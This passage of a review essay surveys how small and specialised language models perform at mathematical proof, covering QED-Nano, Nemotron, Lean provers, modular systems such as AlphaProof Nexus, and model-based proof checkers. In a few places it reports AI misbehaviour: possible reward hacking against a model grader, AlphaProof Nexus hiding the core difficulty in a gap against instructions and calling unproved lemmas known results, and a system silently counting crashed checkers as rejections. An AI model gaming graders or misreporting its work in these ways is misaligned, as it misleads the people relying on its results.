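The finding that the benefit of extra inference depends on task difficulty has held up better than any particular conversion factor between parameters and inference. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives this dependence in a simplified mathematical model, in which extra inference beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the model that scores the answers is good. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the comparison by Snell and colleagues depends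 on the smaller model already having some success, and concludes that such experiments do not provide a general conversion factor.

### Where the returns flatten

Moshkov and colleagues provide some of the clearest figures on hard proofs, using a large model. One version of the model made 128 attempts at each of 30 olympiad-level problems and produced 13 accepted proofs, and the jury gave the best proofs 135 points out of 210. Doubling the number of attempts added one accepted proof and four points. These results don't directly measure small models, but they show that even a large model eventually gains little from more attempts.

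Spending about the same number of extra tokens on 64 attempts by a differently trained version raised the total to 159 points. With 128 attempts each, the second version solved five problems that the first did not, and doubling the first version's attempts solved only one of those five. Extra attempts by one model repeat the same few approaches, whereas a model with different training may try others. A group of different small models might have the same advantage.

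Gains from revision also levelled off. The full system's score for accepted proofs rose from 91 points after the first round to 160 after the second and 167 after the third, and the remaining five rounds added nothing. At the Olympiad itself, the system produced its four complete solutions within 76 minutes. The researchers let it keep running after the contest ended, and with about 610 million more tokens it produced a better solution to Problem 6, which independent graders gave 4 points out of 7, compared with the official score of 1 for its earlier attempt. Its result on Problem 3 did not improve.

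Small models can keep improving over a longer range of compute, partly because they start lower. QED-Nano went from 40% to 57% on a set of olympiad proofs when Qu and colleagues let it use two million tokens per problem instead of 94,000, but it had already reached 54% at 1.6 million. All these problems also have solutions that a talented school student can find. On an open problem, nobody knows in advance whether the model's chance per attempt is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and a long run of failures looks the same in both cases.

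## What small and specialised provers have achieved

The strongest small provers combine distillation, reinforcement learning and a lot of inference-time compute. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from competition problems with known solutions, in prose or in Lean, rather than from research.

### QED-Nano

QED-Nano, which Qu and colleagues released in April 2026, shows that a model with only 4 billion parameters can write proofs in prose without Lean or any other tool. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model, to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then used reinforcement learning with rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro. Each rubric awards points for steps, lists claims that earn nothing, and sets deductions for particular gaps.

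No proof in the imitation training data was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the student often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when it was failing, and repeated itself until it ran out of room. Qu and colleagues think it had learned what long proofs look like without learning to structure one. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its attempts hit the length limit, though further training shortened them. The researchers also found that 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, made better training data than the full set of 7,500, so they started the final model from a version trained on the smaller set.

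The table gives percentage scores on three olympiad-level benchmarks. IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) and ProofBench ask for proofs, while IMO-AnswerBench asks for final answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| The same after distillation | 4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano | 4 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
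| QED-Nano with a harness | 4 | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235 | 34.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 685 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unpublished | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Distillation produced almost all of the improvement in single attempts on IMO-ProofBench. Reinforcement learning added half a point there, but 10 points or more on the other two benchmarks. It also made the model better at building on summaries of its own earlier work, which is useful in a harness.

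The best scores came from a harness in which the model writes several solutions, then writes new ones after reading random selections of the old ones. After several rounds, a language model picks the winner in a knockout tournament. On IMO-ProofBench, this took about 2 million tokens per problem. Three rounds of Reasoning Cache took 237,000 and scored 44%, and the cycle of proving and checking used for DeepSeekMath-V2 took 1.6 million and scored 54%.

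That cycle can lower scores on problems that ask only for an answer. On IMO-AnswerBench, it lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%. During the cycle, the model is prompted to reject arguments that skip details, but on these problems such arguments often reach the right answer.

With its harness, QED-Nano came within two points of Gemini 3 Pro and within one of its teacher, DeepSeekMath-V2, on IMO-ProofBench. Its score varied by about six points between runs, so these gaps mean little. More importantly, the table lists a harness only for QED-Nano. When DeepSeekMath-V2 used its own search procedure, human experts gave it 80.2% on the same benchmark. QED-Nano had therefore caught up with its teacher's ordinary attempts, but not with its teacher's performance with search.

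QED-Nano also used no less computation than its teacher, DeepSeekMath-V2. By the 2N rule, its 2 million tokens take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. DeepSeekMath-V2 has 37 billion active parameters, so it could write about 220,000 tokens with the same computation. Qu and colleagues allowed it at most 128,000 per attempt when they collected its proofs for training. QED-Nano's advantage over its teacher is that it needs less memory and fits on a single chip. Qu and colleagues say it is at least three times cheaper to run than Gemini 3 Pro, though price is only a rough guide to computation.

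### What a human grader found

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the training rubrics and graded the proof benchmarks, so QED-Nano could have learned to write whatever Gemini rewards. An experienced evaluator on the team checked a sample of its proofs, agreed with Gemini on most problems, and found no clear sign of reward hacking.

QED-Nano's individual grades are less encouraging. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluator gave it a total of 7 out of 42 points without a harness and 14 with one. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six with its full search.

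On Problem 2, about two intersecting circles, QED-Nano with its harness wrote a long coordinate calculation that the model grader accepted but the human evaluator gave no points. The proof uses the letter D first for a point and then for the number γ² + Δ², and a later step treats D² as also equal to γ² + Δ². For another geometry problem, the evaluator gave full marks to a coordinate proof but admitted trusting the model grader because the derivation was so complex. Some of the human grades are therefore not independent of the model grader's.

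The harness mostly repaired mistakes that were serious but fixable. On one number theory problem, the model alone got stuck repeating the same equation, but with the harness it produced a complete proof. But on an inequality problem, it scored six points out of seven alone and none with the harness. The proof it wrote with the harness relied on a function being convex, which it isn't. The model calculated the first derivative, called it the second, and missed the error when it checked its work.

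QED-Nano tends to use heavy calculation rather than find the structure of a problem, and Qu and colleagues regard teaching models to have new insights as an unsolved problem. Such a model might be useful for a research lemma that can be proved by a long calculation, as long as someone can check the algebra, but probably not for one that needs a new definition.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small general model

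A small model not specialised in mathematics had already done better in March 2026. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this NVIDIA model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. It has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it needs less computation per token than QED-Nano. They trained it for programming, conversation and many other tasks as well as mathematics. Much of its proof training used 816,000 examples written by a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

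For hard problems, it used the same cycle of proving and checking as DeepSeekMath-V2. In the first round, it wrote 128 proofs and checked each one 64 times, which took more than 8,000 calls to the model. It could then revise the best proofs for several more rounds. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, it scored 35 out of 42. A former Olympiad gold medallist graded every solution except the one to Problem 2, which the researchers gave to a language model because the calculation was so long. This was not an official entry, and the problems had been public for eight months, so contamination could have raised the score.

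On IMO-ProofBench, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 72.9%, compared with 78.6% for DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs under the same grader. On the harder half, the scores were 53.4% and 57.7%. Both models used the same kind of harness, but Nemotron-Cascade 2 has about a twelfth of the active parameters. Its result is much better evidence than QED-Nano's that a small model can come close to a large one at lower cost.

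The grader was a language model, and its first scores were too high. Averaging 64 gradings per proof gave DeepSeekMath-V2 73.8% on the harder half, where human experts had given it 61.9%. Yang and colleagues therefore gave no points to any proof that received a zero in at least one of the 64 gradings. This lowered the large model's score to 57.7%. Nobody checked the small model's score on this benchmark against human grades.

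Their table also lists the scores that human experts gave closed models on the harder half. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.0% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 35.7%, both well below the small model with its harness. Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, scored 91.9%. The first two scores probably come from single responses. If so, comparing them with the small model's score shows how much a harness can add, not how good the underlying models are. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

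Nemotron-Cascade 2 is better at contests than at recalling knowledge. It outscored Qwen3.5-35B, a general model of similar size, on a Harvard-MIT tournament (94.6% against 89.0%) but scored lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (76.1% against 84.2%). This weakness would also matter in research. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model would need pretraining with more knowledge.

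### Nemotron at the 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA also has the best-documented result for a specialised model in an official contest. The system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the 2026 Olympiad scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. However, the Nemotron model it used is not small. All three versions in the system have 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active.

Training and running it took resources that few universities have. The researchers used 512 GB200 chips to train one specialised version on written proofs, and 1,088 for reinforcement learning on the other. During the contest, the system generated 2.31 billion tokens in about 4,800 GPU-hours. The easiest problem needed 5.6 million tokens before the submitted proof was ready, and Problem 2 needed 227 million. The contest run took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by the 2N rule. If QED-Nano wrote its usual number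 of tokens with its prove-and-check harness, it would use less than a three-thousandth of that on six problems.

Moshkov and colleagues also measured what specialisation adds when size stays the same. They had each version work alone on 30 olympiad-level problems, writing, checking and revising its own proofs. A separate jury of models then scored the proofs, and the table shows the points out of 210. The first two columns count only proofs that the version accepted, and the last also counts its best guess on the remaining problems.

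| Version of Nemotron 3 Ultra | After one round | After eight rounds | With best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Trained on written proofs | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

After one round, the version trained on written proofs had twice as many points as the general one, but after eight rounds it was only two points ahead. Specialisation seems to have helped the model find proofs sooner, and extra computation made up for most of the difference. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept a clearer lead when best guesses were counted. Thirty problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and these results do not show whether computation can replace size.

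### Small provers in Lean

Small models compare most favourably with large ones in Lean, where the kernel identifies which of their attempts are correct. The usual test is MiniF2F, whose test set has 244 formal statements, mostly from high-school competitions. The table gives the results that Leang and colleagues collected for their own Pythagoras-Prover, released in June 2026, and for some earlier provers.

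| Prover | Parameters (billions) | Solved in 32 attempts (%) | Best result (%) | Attempts for best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 4 | 86.1 | 89.8 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 7 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 8,192 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 8 | 84.6 | 90.2 | 8,192 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 32 | 89.8 | 93.0 | 2,048 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 32 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 8,192 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 671 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 8,192 |

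The larger prover in each family does better, but training matters more than size when comparing families. The 4-billion-parameter model beats DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover, though the smaller model came out about a year later. The table includes only specialised provers, so it doesn't show how a large general model would do.

The differences amount to a few problems. With 32 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover-4B solved nine more of the 244 than the large DeepSeek prover. The 32-billion-parameter model solved only one more problem with 2,048 attempts than with 1,024. When Leang and colleagues compared the two Pythagoras and two Goedel provers problem by problem, they found that all four solved 203 and none solved 22, half of which were from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four provers' results differed only on the remaining 19 problems.

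Even a perfect score on miniF2F would be weak evidence that a prover can do research mathematics. The prover starts from a formal statement of a problem that people have already solved, usually with a short argument and school mathematics that Lean's library covers well. A research proof may depend on definitions and theorems that the library lacks, and may need dozens of intermediate results that nobody has stated. The miniF2F problems have also been public for years, and every prover that Leang and colleagues tested did worse on altered versions of the problems.

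### PutnamBench and harder tasks in Lean

PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from Putnam competitions held between 1962 and 2023, is more demanding. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of them with 32 attempts per problem, 88 with 1,024, and 93 with 2,048. Its best result is 14% of the problems, compared with 93% on MiniF2F. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem.

Each attempt took about 18,700 tokens, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to make 2,048 attempts at one problem. With the same compute, the model with 400 billion active parameters in the earlier example could produce about 150 traces of 20,000 tokens. Even for the smaller model, 2,048 attempts take a lot of compute, and the last doubling of attempts solved only five more problems.

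Goedel-Prover-V2 uses its computation differently, by correcting its failed proofs. With 32 attempts, it solved 57 problems this way, compared with 48 for Pythagoras-Prover, but with many attempts, starting afresh worked about as well. Leang and colleagues suggest that corrections often preserve a logical error made at the start. A prover that usually starts badly may therefore benefit more from a fresh attempt than from a correction.

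Other provers have since done far better. By 25 August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had solved all 672 problems. The company fine-tuned it to prove that computer programs are correct, but does not give the size of the underlying model, so its success is evidence about specialised systems but does not settle whether a small model could do the same.

The Aleph prover averaged $74, six hours and 2,538 Lean checks per problem, and the most expensive problem cost $1,469. The prover also found that 28 of the formal statements did not match the original English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted its corrections. Small provers tested earlier may have failed some problems because of such errors, but 28 errors are far too few to explain a gap of 579 problems. AlphaProof, whose network has only 3 billion parameters, solved more than half of a smaller set of Putnam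 problems, so small networks can do much better than 14% with enough search and training.

Some tasks in Lean are closer to research. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard collects hard problems that can be stated mostly with definitions already in Lean's library, plus perhaps a page of extra material. Most have already been solved, and the organisers prefer problems with a published solution in ordinary language. One is to prove a result about cyclotomic integers, which are sums of roots of unity. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover is first in the Lean rankings, with 264 problems solved. Leang and colleagues tested Pythagoras-Prover only on competition problems and altered versions of them, so its ability on tasks closer to research is unknown.

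### A specialist in entropy inequalities

A model can be much smaller if it solves only one kind of problem. In *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities*, Wong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to prove inequalities that information theorists use, for example, to find limits on how much data a network can carry.

The entropy H(X) of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is. One basic fact is that two variables together are never more uncertain than the two taken separately, so H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) ≥ 0. An inequality is of Shannon type if it follows from facts like this one and their conditional versions. To prove one, the system repeatedly subtracts an expression that cannot be negative, until nothing remains. Suppose the target is

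H(X) + H(Y) + H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z) ≥ 0

Subtracting H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) leaves H(X,Y) + H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z). This is the same basic fact applied to the pair (X,Y) and Z, so subtracting it leaves zero and completes the proof. Real targets may have 14 variables and more than 20 terms, and the hard part is choosing what to subtract.

The researchers could easily make training problems by adding up random non-negative expressions, since each sum gave a true inequality together with its proof. At test time, the model suggests several next steps, and a program checks each one and works out what remains. A search keeps the 32 remainders whose negative coefficients have the smallest total magnitude, and continues for up to 24 steps.

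The tiny specialised model proved 51 of 60 test inequalities with 10 to 15 variables, although it had trained only on inequalities with at most nine variables. GPT-5.5 proved one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved none. The comparison was uneven, because the specialised model had a checker and a search program, while the general models had to write a whole proof in response to one prompt.

The specialist's results depended heavily on the search program. It solved 25 of a separate set of 30 problems, but only 7 when the search chose among the remainders at random. Wong and colleagues also replaced the specialist in the search with two other general models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Given five small problems each, DeepSeek solved one and GPT-5.4-mini solved none. Both often gave steps in a form that the checker rejected, and neither had been trained on the format. A fairer test would let a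 strong general model write and run its own program, since ordinary linear programming can solve this kind of problem.

Linear programming is also the right standard for judging the specialist's usefulness. Psitip, an existing linear programming prover, proved all 20 test inequalities with 10 or 11 variables within five minutes each, and the specialist proved 19. With 12 or more variables, Psitip proved none of 40 in the time allowed, while the specialist proved 32. The number of basic inequalities that Psitip must load grows roughly as n²2ⁿ for n variables, which makes it about 72 times larger for 15 variables than for 10. The specialist avoids this and needs as little as 2.3 gigabytes of memory.

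However, the problems with 11 to 15 variables may be easier than they look because, to save computation, Wong and colleagues made them by changing the labels in problems with 10. The test set was also synthetic, so it does not show how often the model would help with inequalities that come up in research.

A version with 1.7 billion parameters solved 14 of 30 harder problems, while the smaller one solved 9. Tuning the search raised the smaller model's total to 16, although the researchers chose the settings using the same 30 problems. Widening the search further lowered that total to 10 because it followed too many useless steps.

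### Open problems

There seems to be no public record of a small language model settling a recognised open problem. The nearest result is in *ThetaEvolve*, where Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) improved two numerical records using an 8-billion-parameter general model that DeepSeek had distilled from one of its R1 models.

One of the two problems is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. As in AlphaEvolve, the model modified programs that place the circles. At each step, Wang and colleagues took 32 programs from a store of up to 10,000 and had the model write 16 new versions of each. Another program then scored each version. In some runs, they also trained the model by reinforcement learning as it worked, which generally led to better scores.

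The best sum was 2.63598308, while AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276 with much larger models. The scoring program tolerated overlaps of up to a millionth, but the new packing still beats AlphaEvolve's after its circles are shrunk to remove any overlap. ShinkaEvolve had already reached 2.63598283 with several large closed models. The new sum is higher by less than the tolerance, so the two results are effectively tied.

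The other problem concerns a constant in an inequality about functions combined with themselves. The small model lowered the best known upper bound on this constant from 1.503164 to 1.503133. Both problems remain open, because nobody has proved that the new values are the best possible.

These records show that a small model can contribute something new when a program can score every attempt, though people had to supply the scoring program, a starting program and a description of promising approaches. The fact that no small model has solved an open problem is only weak evidence that none can, because laboratories mostly try their largest models on such problems and failures usually go unreported.

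## Modular systems that divide the work

The 8-billion-parameter model in *ThetaEvolve* improved two numerical records with the help of two programs. One scored everything the model wrote, and the other chose which earlier attempts it should build on. This suggests a way to do research mathematics with modest models. The approach assumes that dividing the work among separate parts gives better results and that the parts can then be small, though either claim could be true without the other.

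### The parts, followed through one problem

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. One of the open problems it solved was number 125 in an online catalogue of Erdős's problems. The table lists the usual parts of a modular system and what did each part's job on problem 125.

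| Part | Job | For Problem 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Formaliser | Translates a statement or proof into Lean | Volunteers, who wrote the Lean statement |
| Literature search | Finds known results | None |
| Proposer | Chooses an approach and writes the proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Symbolic or numerical tool | Does a narrow task, such as algebra or proving a small lemma | AlphaProof |
| Checker | Looks for errors | Lean, with Gemini 3.0 Flash ranking unfinished proofs |
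| Reviser | Repairs or extends an attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Controller | Decides what to work on next | An ordinary Python program |

The problem concerns the set A of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and the set B of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, which means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N once N is large. Counting alone doesn't settle this. Up to N, A has roughly N^0.63 members and B has roughly N^0.5, which gives more than enough pairs to cover every number.

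The controller gave Gemini some earlier attempts with their ratings. Gemini reasoned for five minutes, answered no, and wrote a proof with four gaps, each marked `sorry`. AlphaProof filled three of them in ten minutes. It failed on the fourth, which contained nearly the whole problem, so Gemini broke that one into three simpler lemmas. One lemma is that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, and another is that the sums miss an interval near such a pair. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest members of A and B below these powers are 121 and 85, which add to 206, and any sum that uses a larger member is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. The proof uses such intervals at many scales to show that the lower density is zero. AlphaProof proved the three lemmas in under three minutes, and a checking program confirmed that the proof was complete and the statement unchanged.

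The system had already proved an earlier version of the statement, which used a different notion of density. That proof led people to notice the ambiguity and correct it. The system then solved the corrected version too.

In *QED* (2026), the checkers receive only the problem and the finished proof, so the proposer's reasoning can't bias their checks. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a prover with 12 subagents, including one that shortens verified proofs and keeps the original as a backup. A separate system can also do the formalisation. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports turning a paper on Erdős Problem 1051 into 8,513 lines of Lean, after Google's Aletheia had solved the main case in prose.

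Literature search matters partly because problems listed as open may already have solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an AI search through 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. The search produced 13 successes, some of which were solutions found in the literature.

### What dividing the work adds

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full system on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in early 2026, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed searches. If every search had cost $300, the total would be almost $12,000 per solution, and failed searches probably cost more because they ran to the limit.

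To find out which parts mattered, the researchers compared four versions on the nine solved problems:

- *Basic*: several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each editing a Lean file and reading Lean's error messages.
- *With AlphaProof*: the copies can also ask AlphaProof to fill gaps.
- *With evolution*: the copies share a store of unfinished proofs. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranks these seven at a time, and the controller favours proofs that rank highly or that it has rarely tried.
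- *Full*: the system has both AlphaProof and evolution.

The basic version solved all nine problems. On the six discussed in most detail, adding AlphaProof made little difference on four and reduced the cost on the other two, although the comparison leaves out AlphaProof's own cost of about $60 per problem. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler ones on Problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the rest. The shared store helped only when several copies used it at once, and a single copy using it did worse than the basic loop.

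The comparison favoured the full system, because it used exactly the nine problems that system had solved. Nobody knows whether the basic version would have solved any of the other 344. The bias makes the basic version's nine successes more impressive, and Tsoukalas and colleagues, who had expected simple loops to be too weak, call the result surprising.

A simple loop did even better on the OEIS conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave newer general models the same 492 statements, with a command line, a text editor and a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. Each solution cost $6 to $10 on average, about the same as for Nexus. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate harness with subagents and memory raised the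 score.

Adamczewski takes this as support for giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them. But the models were also newer. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nobody ran in the simple loop on these conjectures. The loop also included Python and a computer algebra system, while the proposer in Nexus could only edit Lean files and call AlphaProof. Several of the solutions are counterexamples that would be hard to find without computing, such as the one to a conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun that holds for small n but fails at n = 550,172. Numerical tools may therefore have helped more than the evolutionary search did.

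Experiments that remove one part at a time also suggest that most of the extra parts do little except save money. *VERITAS* (2026) tests a Lean system with two general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Removing the planner, the library search, the automation or the search tree changed the number of solved theorems by at most two. Hiding failed attempts and Lean's error messages reduced the number by four with one model and five with the other. A critic that judged partial work cut the cost of the search by 29% with one model and 21% with the other. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), replacing a controller that adapted to the problem with a fixed order of steps raised the cost by 39.9%, though its theorems are about computer programs.

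The most important division thus seems to be between a proposer and a reliable checker. Without a reliable checker, dividing the work can do harm. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three runs of a system that tried to solve an open problem in prose, with language models as its only checkers. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. The system accepted a proof only if three checkers agreed, but in 10 of 12 rounds at least one checker crashed or gave an unreadable answer. The system counted these failures as rejections and reported no error. One checker approved three supposed solutions that another rejected. The system also saved lemmas to use in later attempts, but 24 of the 93 came from rejected arguments, with no note of what was wrong with those arguments.

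### Small models as checkers

Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, so the checker is a natural candidate for a small model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on three collections of olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. In the two collections graded out of seven, only proofs with full marks counted as correct. The checkers saw no marking scheme or reference solution.

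The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs that a checker accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%, whatever the mix of proofs. Averaged over the collections and three prompts, the six models' scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only two of the four open-weight models have fewer than 40 billion parameters; the other two have 120 and 122 billion.

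Nearly all of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the open-weight models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often than the large closed models did. The two groups rejected correct proofs about equally often. Sometimes a checker repeated a bad argument and agreed with it, or filled in a missing step itself and then passed the proof as complete. The open-weight models also gave different verdicts more often when asked about the same proof three times.

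Naik and colleagues then divided the checking among several prompts. Their final method calls the model 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts, such as one that asks it to test every use of a theorem. The method accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On one collection of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above both closed models, and on another the small model matched them. Using the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, and merging the prompts into one hardly helped. This is good evidence that dividing the work can improve a checker. However, the closed models made only one call per proof, so the results don't show how the small model would compare if they used the same method. The researchers also used Claude Code to search for the prompts and GPT-5 Mini to label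 errors, so large closed models helped to build the checker, although it runs without them.

The remaining errors would matter in research. On a collection of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with all 12 calls still accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs in a single call. If a proposer wrote 1,000 proofs of an open problem and 10 were correct, a checker with GPT-OSS-120B's error rates would pass about 9 correct proofs and 139 wrong ones.

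Olympiad proofs may also have been easier for the checkers because such proofs use little outside knowledge. A research proof may apply a theorem from a specialised paper, and a small model that hasn't learned the theorem can't check whether the proof states it correctly.

### Small models as proposers

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried cheaper proposers on the nine Erdős problems, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic loop with Gemini 3.0 Flash and then with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They allowed 100 attempts per problem and 24 hours. Neither model solved any of the nine. Flash with AlphaProof's help also failed on all nine, as did AlphaProof alone with about 64 TPU-hours per problem.

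AlphaProof's failure is informative because its network has only 3 billion parameters. On Problem 125, it lacked a way to find the right lemmas, but it could prove every one of them within minutes once Gemini 3.1 Pro had chosen them.

This is the most direct evidence that a modular system needs a strong proposer, but it does not show that the proposer must be large. Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Flash models, which may well have more than 40 billion parameters. They are also general models without special training in Lean. AlphaProof ran without the test-time training that produced its best results. The choice of problems again favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finally, a model that succeeds in 3% of its attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

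The weakness of cheaper models may also be temporary. In Adamczewski's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash in a simple loop settled more than twice as many OEIS conjectures as the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had in the full Nexus system. Those conjectures were probably easier than the Erdős problems, and most had received little attention.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A weaker model has a better chance of proposing something useful when a program can measure partial progress. This is the idea behind FunSearch, which Google DeepMind later extended into AlphaEvolve. In both systems, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and the search keeps the programs that score well.

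Suppose the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 9 so that no three are evenly spaced. A simple program counts up from 1 and takes every number it can, which gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, a score of 4. If a modified program finds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, it scores 5 and replaces the original. The model doesn't have to explain why the change worked, and most of its suggestions can be useless.

A proof has no such score, because Lean reports only whether it is complete. An attempt with one gap may be almost finished, or the gap may be as hard as the original problem. AlphaProof Nexus therefore uses a language model to estimate which unfinished proofs are promising, and these estimates are less reliable than a count of numbers.

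Model size seems to matter less in this kind of search. The small model in *ThetaEvolve* slightly beat AlphaEvolve's much larger ones at packing circles, so that problem did not need a large model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the systems also differed in other ways. For example, ThetaEvolve trained its model during the search. But few open problems have a useful score, because most ask for a general proof.

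### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

One of the most striking results from a modular system came in November 2026, when the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials in n bits whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. Take the polynomial

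f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. x₃ has influence 0.01, and x₁ and x₂ each have influence 0.02. According to the conjecture, however many bits there are, at least one has influence no smaller than a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree.

The probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about its input is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads the input. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial is almost constant. The conjecture would imply that this takes few steps, and therefore that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

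PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. Lean accepted the proof, and the system later improved the result twice. This is an important success for a modular system, but it reveals little about what the system contributed. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared with the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, since he assumes the company had tried it. If it had, PSI might have succeeded because of its harness or because of its choice of model.

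The result shows that a company can settle a major problem without training its own large model, although this company needed access to one that the public could not use.

### Does the hardest part set the limit?

According to Aarhus University, where one of the mathematicians behind AlphaProof Nexus works, the strongest systems are typically harnesses around the leading companies' general models. A sceptic could therefore object to the whole modular approach. If a proof needs one difficult idea, the system can do no better than the part that has to find it, and adding small models to check a large model's proposals leaves mathematicians as dependent on the large model as before.

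The failures of AlphaProof Nexus support the objection. Tsoukalas and colleagues read its highest-rated attempts at a sample of unsolved problems. Many had moved the core difficulty into a single gap that restated the target in slightly different words, so one piece of the divided problem was as hard as the whole. The system did this despite instructions not to. In other attempts, the gaps were lemmas that the model wrongly described as known results.

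Despite this objection about dependence, small parts can still greatly reduce the computation a system needs. Some systems check each proof 64 times. If a check takes a quarter as many tokens as a proof, checking takes 16 times as much computation as writing. A checker that needed a tenth of the computation per token would then reduce the total by about 85%, if it were accurate enough.

New ideas also do not always have to come from a language model. When AlphaProof Nexus worked on a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, it first solved an easier version than Green had intended. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended statement, based on a group with three elements. The researchers stated this counterexample in Lean, and the system proved that it worked. A mathematician who already has an idea could likewise use small models to test it and fill in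 routine steps.

Evidence from 2026 supports the objection for problems where neither a calculation nor a person supplies the idea. Mathematicians could use a large open-weight model as the proposer without the companies' permission, but they would still need expensive hardware.

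## Open problems solved by large general models, and the compute used

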